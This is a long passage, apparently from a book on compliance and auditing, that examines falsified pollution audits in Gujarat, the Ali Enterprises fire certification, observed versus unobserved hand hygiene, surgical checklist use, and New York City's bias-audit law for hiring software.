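Oliva had to infer cheating in Mexico City from patterns in the test records, but economists in the Indian state of Gujarat measured it directly by sending technicians to the chimneys and wastewater outlets that private auditors had already reported on. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what the technicians found and what happened when the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors.

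### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat has about 5 percent of India's population but 19 percent of its registered manufacturing output. It also has three of the country's five most polluted rivers. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court responded to the apparent failure of government inspections by requiring the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit. The plants hired and paid private firms to do most of these audits.

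An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the Board. Each team of four needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, could audit at most 15 plants a year and had to renew its certification every two years. No audit firm could cover the same plant for more than three years in a row. The Board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. It could also close a plant that filed no report, or have its water and electricity cut off.

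Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Among plants that stayed under the old system during the experiment, those that reported paying for an audit paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and made up the results.

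The plants, the auditors and the Board all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and officials gave the reports little more than a formal review. In 2005 a group of industrialists sued to end the programme, complaining that the Board had never acted on the reports, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the Board to follow up on the auditors' findings. Until then, the audits resembled the ceremonial inspections that Meyer and Rowan described.

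### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles (dust and droplets) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met this limit. They reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit for 73 percent of plants.

This bunching is suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. Plants might clean their emissions just enough to stay legal because pollution control costs money, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. To test these explanations, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places with the same methods. In these back-checks, only 19 percent of plants fell in the narrow band, and 59 percent were above the limit.

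The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who took no sample could not know that a plant was clean, and inventing a figure just below the limit cost less than measuring and was unlikely to attract attention. Across all the pollutants, 56 percent of back-check readings were within the limit, and the auditors falsely reported a further 29 percent as compliant.

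Part of this gap may reflect real changes in pollution. Plants knew the dates of the audits but not of the back-checks, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. But this would not explain why auditors missed the cleanest plants, or why auditors in the experiment reported far more violations once their incentives changed, even though they still arranged their visits in advance.

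### A different way to choose and pay auditors

The experiment covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed a private audit. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers placed 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit. The engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the chance of a check, but not which readings the colleges would choose.

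In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check, scaled it by how much readings normally varied, and combined the results into one score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

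With random assignment, an auditor no longer loses future work by failing a plant, because the plant can neither dismiss nor rehire him. Duflo and colleagues thought the parts of the reform would work best together. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win work despite the back-checks. If the fee did not cover sampling, even an independent auditor could not afford to do it.

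### More honest reports

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. The reform also removed about 70 percent of the auditors' understatement of pollution levels. Some falsification probably continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 percent of plants as just below the limit for suspended particles, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

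The same audit firms reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings under the two sets and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The firms were evidently capable of honest work but had little reason to do it under the old system.

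The trial cannot establish which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Testing the parts separately would have needed a larger sample. Some weaker evidence suggests that the bonus mattered. Pollution readings in the reformed audits jumped when the bonus began, at the start of the second year, while readings under the old rules stayed roughly flat. But the bonus began for all the reformed audits at once, so anything else that changed for them then could have caused the jump.

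Back-checks may also have improved reporting on their own. Towards the end of the trial, the colleges began back-checking plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked then reported more accurately at those plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. The researchers treat this result as tentative.

### Which plants cut their pollution

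About six months after the last audits, technicians measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation is a measure of how much readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few very dirty plants under the old rules contributed to this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argued against the cap because the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but those plants do not account for all of it.

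Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth or so of readings. The rest hardly changed, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance. A plant could cut its pollution substantially and still break the law. Among plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, the average back-check reading for one common measure of water pollution was 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. If that measure had fallen by the average reduction for water pollutants, it would still have been about 130.

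The Board's penalties probably explain why the other plants did so little. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over the limit, fewer than 10 percent of the Board's responses were closure warnings or orders to disconnect the power. That share was over 70 percent for plants at more than ten times the limit. In terms of the expected-penalty model, honest audits made every polluter more likely to be caught, but only the worst faced a penalty large enough to justify the cost of cleaning up.

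The reform did not lead more plants to file audit reports. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of the plants under the new rules filed none, similar to the share under the old rules. Some said they were exempt and others had closed, but Duflo and colleagues also found signs that especially dirty plants avoided reporting. Even so, they estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They called these figures far from definitive, partly because the costs left out some of the plants' spending on reducing pollution.

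### Twice as many inspections

The same team ran a second experiment alongside the first to test whether more government inspections would also help, and included plants that did not need an audit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the Board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

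*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a preliminary analysis for the trial's funder, reports that recently retired Board staff raised the average at plants assigned extra visits from about two inspections a year to four. The Board cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. But their pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower than at other plants, a difference that could have been due to chance.

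The first explanation was that several steps lay between an inspection and a penalty. The 2018 article emphasises how inspections were targeted. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme violators than the Board's own visits did. The two explanations are compatible, because a visit to a plant slightly over the limit would rarely lead to a severe penalty.

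Duflo and colleagues then used a model of the Board's decisions to simulate the same number of visits with officials choosing the plants. The simulated visits reduced pollution three times as much as random ones. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to apply the simple inspection game too literally. Every breach in that game carried the same fine, whereas violations and penalties in Gujarat varied enormously, and random visits made no use of what officials already knew about the plants.

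Random selection worked better for back-checks because auditors could not tell which readings the colleges would repeat, so they had to treat every reading as one that might be checked. A regulator could use both methods by sending inspectors to the plants it suspects most and choosing at random which audits to repeat.

Together, the experiments suggest that the Board needed better information more than additional visits. The 2018 article found that the Board knew little about how much individual plants polluted, despite its aggressive targeting. Audits could supply that information, but plants would presumably respond only if they expected the Board to act on it. Neither experiment varied the penalties, so this is inferred from which plants cleaned up. If the Board had kept ignoring honest reports, plants might have learned to ignore them too, and a two-year trial may have been too short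 to show this.

### From experiment to regulation

Gujarat's Board approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and issued revised rules in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which funded the trial. The new rules assign auditors at random, fix their fees in advance and have academic experts recheck their work. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre whose members ran the trial, describes these changes as part of what the experiment tested. Neither account mentions the accuracy bonus among the new rules, although the second-year jump in reported pollution suggests the bonus may have mattered.

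India's 2018 clean-air programme encouraged other states to copy the Gujarat scheme, and the EPA cited the trial in guidance to American regulators. These decisions show that officials found the evidence persuasive, but they are not a replication. 3ie reports no measurements of how accurate Gujarat's audits have been since 2015. Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might fade, for instance if back-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

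India's 2025 national audit rules forbid auditors to have relationships with the industries they audit, but do not address the conflict of interest that arises from how auditors are paid, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Fees must follow any guidelines the central government issues.

### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

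A certificate that nobody independently rechecks can also hide an immediate danger to life. On 11 September 2012, fire burned through the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, a chronology by the labour-rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, gives a death toll of 259 from an initial inquiry and a later figure of 262. The victims were hard to identify because many bodies were badly burnt and most workers had no formal contract.

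Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that the certificate meant the factory had met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. No law required it, but the factory's customers could rely on it much as a regulator relies on an audit.

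A federal report on the fire found no fire alarms and two permanently locked exits on the second floor. Grids covered the windows. The owners had illegally built a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Whatever started the fire, these conditions made it much harder to escape.

Four organisations were involved in the certification. Social Accountability International had created the standard and a related body accredited the certifiers, but neither inspected factories. RINA issued the certificate but had subcontracted the visits to RI&CA, which carried out its audits in June and July. RI&CA was not accredited and approved an unusually high proportion of Pakistani factories, according to Clean Clothes Campaign.

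RINA (2018) maintained that the factory had met the standard when the auditors visited. It cited the company's earlier actions and photographs taken after the fire as evidence that conditions had changed substantially in the two months since the audit. In 2013 it had also claimed that pictures showed emergency exits and evacuation plans. RINA said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot compare the auditors' findings with the federal report.

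Some of this defence is plausible, since a manager can unlock a door for an auditor and lock it again afterwards. In testimony that Clean Clothes Campaign published, one former worker said that fire extinguishers appeared only when auditors came. Other survivors said that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about working conditions. If these accounts are true, the factory may have looked safer during audits than it normally was. But window grids and a mezzanine are harder to hide than a locked door, so RINA's explanation is less convincing for them unless they were new.

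The main customer, the German clothing retailer KiK, also said it had relied on checks by others. According to KiK's statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, an outside company had audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until no fire-safety findings remained. Critics argue in the Centre's *Pakistan* that the SA8000 certificate left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the factory safer. The certificate was only three weeks old, so it cannot explain years of neglect, but the earlier audits may have removed that incentive.

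After the fire, the standard's owner banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan, and the accrediting body revised the standard's fire-safety requirements. KiK eventually contributed $5.9 million in relief and compensation. When Clean Clothes Campaign compiled its chronology, RINA and the two organisations behind the standard had paid the families nothing. An unannounced return visit in July or August, like the back-checks in Gujarat, could have found the locked exits before the fire.

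## Hand hygiene and surgical checklists in hospitals

In Gujarat, factories saved money by polluting and their auditors did so by not measuring the pollution. Hospital staff gain far less by skipping a precaution. A nurse who doesn't clean her hands before touching a patient saves less than a minute, and she knows why the rule exists. Yet hospital staff often skip hand hygiene and surgical safety checks, and official figures leave out much of this.

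Hand hygiene rules in many countries follow the "five moments" of the World Health Organization (WHO). Staff should clean their hands before touching a patient, before a sterile procedure, after contact with body fluids, after touching the patient and after touching the patient's surroundings. A squirt of alcohol rub is usually enough.

In Australia, auditors watch staff on the wards and calculate the percentage of observed hand hygiene moments at which they cleaned their hands. The national health statistics agency, AIHW, publishes the results for each public hospital in *Hand hygiene*. The latest national rate is 86.8 percent, against a benchmark of 80 percent, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2026). A poor result has mild consequences. In the state of Victoria, a hospital that misses the 85 percent target can expect to be asked for commentary,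 according to Safer Care Victoria's *Hand hygiene standards and reporting*. In the United States, the Joint Commission's surveyors used to look mainly at whether a hospital had an improvement programme that was making progress. They now cite any single failure they see during patient care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The Joint Commission now cites individual hand hygiene noncompliance as deficiency*.

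### What dispensers record when the auditor leaves

People often change their behaviour when they know somebody is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) measured it in two units of a Canadian hospital. For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub and tracked where the hospital's auditors were. The auditors did not announce themselves, but they wore white coats. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew the research question, according to Medical Xpress' *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014).

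Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same time. The same dispensers had averaged 1.07 uses an hour in the week before. The rate was only 1.50 in the last few minutes before auditors came, which suggests that they had not just happened to arrive at busy times. The rate did not change significantly inside patient rooms, which auditors rarely entered. The system could not detect whether staff needed to clean their hands each time, so the figures measure the reaction to auditors but not the compliance rate.

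*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) estimates how often staff in a German intensive care unit complied when unobserved. The researchers fitted the unit with dispensers that reported each use by Wi-Fi, and a trained student observed openly on ten mornings. The student recorded 70 percent compliance. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour during these sessions and 2.6 times in the same rooms on other mornings. Hand cleaning returned to its usual level as soon as the student left. Rahe and colleagues put the difference between observed and other mornings at 24 percent and the unobserved compliance rate at about 53 percent. However, their two averages imply a drop of a third, which would make the unobserved rate about 47 percent.

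An Australian teaching hospital found a much larger gap when it ran automated counting alongside its compulsory audits in 2014 and 2015. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* (2018) reports that the auditors' figures were 55 to 64 percentage points higher than the automated ones on a medical ward, and 31 to 32 points higher on a surgical ward. According to Open Forum's *Hospital hand hygiene may be worse than reported*, Mary-Louise McLaws, who led the study, said compliance fell from 94 to 30 percent outside the daily 20-minute audit. Auditors saw an average of 255 opportunities for hand hygiene in each reporting period, while the automated system logged 147,308.

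Such a gap could come partly from how hand hygiene opportunities are counted. A sensor may register an opportunity when a nurse only walks up to a bed to talk, which would make the automated rate too low. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* tested this in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. When people and sensors counted at the same time, people recorded 64.7 percent compliance and sensors 70.6 percent. With no observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3 percent. The counting method therefore does not explain the gap in São Paulo, but this may not hold for the Australian hospital, which used different equipment.

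Not every study finds a gap between open and covert observation. *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* reports 58.4 percent compliance under open observation in Iranian intensive care units and 60.3 percent under covert observation. Staff there may not have minded being watched, or they may have recognised the covert observers. Some official rates are also low, such as the 32.4 percent for April to June 2026 in *Staff Hand Hygiene Audit Results* (2026) from PHSA, a health authority in British Columbia. The authority chooses which units to audit partly by infection risk and earlier results, so compliance across all its wards may be higher.

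Average compliance rates can mislead even if each observation is accurate. *Doctor, do you have a moment?*, an analysis of Australia's national figures when the threshold was 70 percent, found that doctors consistently fell below it while nurses' higher rates raised the average. In 68 percent of hospitals, compliance before touching a patient was also below the threshold. American expert guidance, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, advises hospitals not to use open observation to estimate routine compliance, but still recommends it for correcting mistakes during high-risk procedures.

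### Forgetting, hurrying and habit

The number of times staff must clean their hands is a better starting point for explaining partial compliance than the expected-penalty model. That model explains little here, because staff save only seconds by skipping hand cleaning and rarely face a penalty. The Australian hospital's automated count works out at more than a thousand opportunities a day. At 20 seconds each, cleaning hands every time would take the staff over six hours a day in total.

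Tiredness and workload make omissions more likely. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2015) analysed electronic records of more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 American hospitals. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift, and by more when the work was intense. Compliance was better after longer breaks between shifts. The rules and penalties did not change during the shift, so calculations about penalties do not easily explain this pattern.

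Habit also affects which moments staff miss. McLaws said that clinicians are more likely to clean their hands after touching a patient than before, because they feel a need to protect themselves. Cleaning beforehand protects the patient, but the carer feels no dirt or danger to remind them. In the German unit, staff used about the same amount of hand rub each time whether or not anyone was watching. Rahe and colleagues suggest that pressing the lever two or three times soon becomes almost unconscious.

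An observer could improve compliance by reminding staff of the rule or by making them worry about what a colleague will think. The German figures partly support the second explanation. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 percent compliance in the same unit over the years, compared with the student's 70 percent. A reminder should work equally well whoever gives it, so the difference suggests that staff respond to the observer's rank. However, the specialist's audits took place at other times and may have differed in other ways. If staff do respond to rank, they are responding to a social penalty, but this does not mean they deliberately evade the rule when alone. A nurse who forgets has not weighed the chance of being caught.

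### The surgical checklist

Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses go through the WHO's 19-item surgical safety checklist together. It requires the team to stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm aloud who the patient is, what operation they are about to do and where on the body. They also introduce themselves, discuss what might go wrong and count the sponges and needles at the end.

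Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients from before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 from afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large fall in deaths (P = 0.003). But the study had no control group, and fewer than 100 patients died across both periods.

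Surgical teams still left out steps after the checklist was introduced. Haynes and colleagues recorded six basic safety steps, such as checking the patient's airway and giving antibiotics in time. Teams completed all six for 34.2 percent of patients before the checklist and 56.7 percent afterwards. At one hospital this share was 94 percent in both periods, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better communication within teams, which the researchers could not measure, may have contributed to that fall, as may something unrelated to the checklist.

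### Ontario's near-perfect returns

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of surgery before adoption with three months afterwards at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. More than a third of these hospitals had introduced their checklists in April 2010.

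After adjustment for patient differences, the rate of death in hospital or within 30 days went from 0.71 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.76) to 0.65 percent (0.60 to 0.70). The odds of death were 9 percent lower (interval 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher), so the difference could have been due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Hospitals across the province reported using the checklist in 92 percent of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98 percent after that.

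The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths, since nearly 1,500 patients died in the two periods, though some defenders of the checklist thought it too small to detect the benefit. Three earlier before-and-after studies, pooled in a review that Urbach and colleagues cite, had suggested a 43 percent fall, with an interval from 24 to 58 percent. Ontario's interval does not overlap with that range, but it is consistent with a smaller benefit. If the measured fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. In the 2009 study, the hospitals in high-income countries also recorded a fall that was not statistically significant, from 0.9 to 0.6 percent.

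Another objection was that Urbach and colleagues measured results too soon, before teams had learned to use the checklist well. But they began counting three months after each hospital adopted it, whereas Haynes and colleagues began in the first week of use and still recorded a large effect. Longer follow-up in Ontario gave similar results, so short follow-up cannot explain the difference by itself. The eight hospitals in the Haynes study also had more help. Each had a local investigator leading the project, support from management and a visit from the main researchers.

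### Ticking the box without the conversation

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial alongside the Ontario study. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises his doubts about the compliance the hospitals reported. A nurse often decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry had not required formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some educational programme. Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor use of the checklist might explain their result. They also thought earlier studies might have overstated the checklist's effect, because staff who knew researchers were interested could have worked more carefully.

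Urbach and colleagues had no observations of Ontario's operating theatres, but studies elsewhere make Leape's explanation plausible. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed it in only 39 percent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a completed checklist. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because teams probably skip more items in emergencies, when patients are also more likely to die.

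Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, sent observers to 142 operations at an American children's hospital that reported 100 percent compliance with the part of the list due before the first cut. No team carried out every item, and the average was about four out of 13. Filling in the record had become a separate task from talking through the checklist, and the people checking compliance saw only the record. A nurse could complete the form honestly if she thought it covered only whether the team had paused before the first cut, since it had no question about who had listened.

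Rank and time pressure help explain why teams skip the conversation. Stephanie Russ and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room*, observed teams at ten English hospitals. On average, teams checked about two-thirds of the items. Some team members were absent in more than 40 percent of cases, and the team failed to stop and concentrate in more than 70 percent. Teams did better when the surgeon led the check. A junior nurse who reads the list to a surgeon busy with something else has to interrupt or carry on without an answer. After enough uneventful operations, answering "yes" can become automatic, as it can for people who approve an AI system's actions all day.

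Later programmes paid more attention to how teams used the list. Hospitals in South Carolina volunteered for a programme in which they adapted the checklist and received coaching. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-Based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, report that the 30-day death rate fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent between 2010 and 2013 at the 14 hospitals that completed it. At the state's other hospitals, the rate went from 3.50 to 3.71 percent. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may well have more committed managers.

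Scotland introduced the checklist nationally between 2008 and 2010 as part of a wider safety programme. George Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found in *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland by Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* that the death rate among surgical patients fell from 0.76 percent in 2000 to 0.46 percent in 2014. Most of the improvement came after the checklist was introduced, and there was no similar change among patients who had no surgery. Other parts of the safety programme may explain some of the improvement, and researchers who had helped to develop the checklist took part in both studies. Still, the results suggest that a checklist can reduce deaths when hospitals spend time on how teams talk to each other, though probably by less than the 2009 study implied.

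### Which gains lasted

Audits alone seem to have little lasting effect on hand hygiene. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues found that dispenser use near an auditor rose about two and a half times on two Toronto transplant wards, but the increase did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. Rahe and colleagues studied a German hospital that had spent years on training, reminders and feedback, and had given its intensive care staff extra training just before the study. They concluded that further training is unlikely to help people who already know the rule.

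Feedback produced mixed results. *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* used covert camera recordings to compare compliance in an intensive care unit in 2017 and 2019–2020. By the second period, observers had spent over a year correcting staff on the spot. Compliance rose from 13 to 52 percent before sterile procedures and from 25 to 48 percent after contact with body fluids, but fell from 55 to 33 percent before ordinary contact with a patient. Across all five moments when staff should clean their hands, compliance was 41 percent in the first period and 42 percent in the second, although some of the samples were small. If feedback caused the changes, staff may have concentrated on the moments that seemed most dangerous.

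Gains can also fade when a programme stops. An abstract posted by ACIPC, the Australasian professional body for infection control, describes an attempt to raise hand hygiene compliance on two wards with automated monitoring. Compliance on the surgical ward rose by 11 percentage points, to 60 percent, then fell by nine points when nobody refreshed the programme. The medical ward did not improve.

Continuous monitoring of individuals has worked better. Bradley Staats and colleagues followed 71 hospital units for three and a half years in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017). Compliance rose substantially after monitoring began, then gradually declined from its peak. In units that switched the system off, compliance fell below its level before monitoring. Monitoring evidently did not create a habit, and staff may have come to rely on it.

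Changes to where and when people do a task may last longer, because they rely less on memory. When the eight hospitals introduced the surgical checklist, three of them began giving antibiotics in the operating theatre, where the team also confirmed the dose aloud. Staff had often given the drugs on the ward, where delays were common. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56 to 83 percent. Haynes and colleagues followed the hospitals for less than a year, so they could not establish whether this improvement lasted.

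## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023, requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of some of the software they use to choose staff. The city has no list of the employers who use such software, whereas a hospital auditor can see which nurses are due to clean their hands. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, so the law offers early evidence of what happens when third-party audits of AI become compulsory.

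### Three duties and a daily fine

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or sort people for a job or promotion, if it replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and post a summary of the results on the employer's website. The employer must also tell applicants in the city that software will assess them and on which characteristics.

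According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must also tell applicants that they can request a different selection process. But the employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability, so many people can opt out only by not applying.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. Applicants have no right to sue under the law.

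An employer whose audit finds bias can keep using the software. The department says in its guidance that employers need not act on the results, as the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out. Lawmakers relied on publicity instead. Applicants could avoid employers with poor results, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer software.

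### Working out an impact ratio

The audit looks for disparate impact, which means that one group succeeds less often than another, whatever the employer intended. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 applicants and passes some of them on to a recruiter:

| Group | Applicants | Passed on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 250 | 100 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.90 |
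| Black men | 250 | 90 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 250 | 75 | 30% | 0.75 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For Black women in this invented example, it is 30 percent divided by 40 percent, or 0.75. If the auditor compared applicants only by sex, the rates would be 33 percent for women and 38 percent for men, and the ratio would be 0.87. Comparing only Black with white applicants also gives 0.87. The 0.75 appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the law requires.

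American regulators and employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. This rule of thumb is known as the "four-fifths rule", but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

Auditors may omit any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because small numbers give unreliable rates. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20 percent of ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. Employers who use the same vendor's software may also pool their data, which could hide one employer's poor record in the average.

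Auditors can calculate these ratios because they can count thousands of past decisions made with hiring software. No comparable record of harm exists for an AI system that might one day help someone build a weapon, so bias audits provide little evidence about whether auditors could measure severe risks, even if every employer in New York complied.

### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audit reports and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its profiles on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

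The material was hard to find. Some employers put it at the bottom of a web page, and others put it in a careers FAQ or a separate document. The students also confused it with privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31 percent of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were in fact audit reports. Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, then emailed the employers to check for anything missed and found two more reports.

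The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so shops and warehouses may differ. It also included employers that an earlier search had found posting reports, which probably made the 5 percent posting rate too high for employers in general. However, the students did not apply for jobs and could not see notices emailed to applicants.

### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues described the 5 percent posting rate as "null compliance" rather than mass disobedience. They meant that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation, because they cannot tell whether the law applied to the employer. An employer with no report on its website may not use hiring software, or may have judged, honestly or conveniently, that its software falls outside the law. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have received an audit report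 and hidden or withheld it.

Victorian vaccination officers could work from the register of births, but New York has no register of hiring tools and no central collection of audit reports. Without knowing how many employers the law covers, nobody can calculate what share of them comply. An increase in published reports could mean better compliance or simply wider use of the software.

Of the 26 employers that answered emails from Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right. Surveys suggest that AI is widespread in recruitment, but much of it schedules interviews or does other work that the law does not cover. Any that were wrong risked little by claiming an exemption, because the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. The replies therefore do not show how many of the 23 were outside the law's scope.

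Mandated audits of other AI systems would have the same problem if companies could decide for themselves whether the duty applied. The problem may matter less for the largest AI developers, because few companies train the most capable models and regulators know who they are.

### How the same software can be in or out of scope

The employer's discretion comes mainly from the word "substantially". The department's rules limit the word to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human decision.

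Suppose two companies use the same program to score applicants from 0 to 100. The first needs an audit because it gives the score more weight than anything else, while the second does not because it weighs the score and the interview equally. Someone who sends the same application to both has the law's protection only at the first.

This test depends on practice inside the company, which outsiders cannot observe. A company could adopt a policy of equal weighting while its busy recruiters call the applicants with the highest scores. To discover this decoupling, which might be unintentional, the department would have to interview the recruiters or examine their decisions, because the company's website would look the same either way.

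Employers can also avoid the duty by no longer using the software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. This complies with the law, but whether it makes hiring fairer depends on the recruiters who took over. Another employer posted an audit report with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool. Some employers evidently do more than they think the law requires, which makes the compliance rate even harder to estimate.

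Newer state laws use broader wording. Colorado's covers technology that employers use to "materially influence" important decisions, and Connecticut's has a similar test, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). An employer would find it harder to escape these tests by giving the software's score the same weight as an interview. But "materially influence" is still open to interpretation, and people at an October 2026 hearing on Colorado's draft rules asked what it meant. A federal court has put enforcement in Colorado on hold.

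### Why an honest audit may go unpublished

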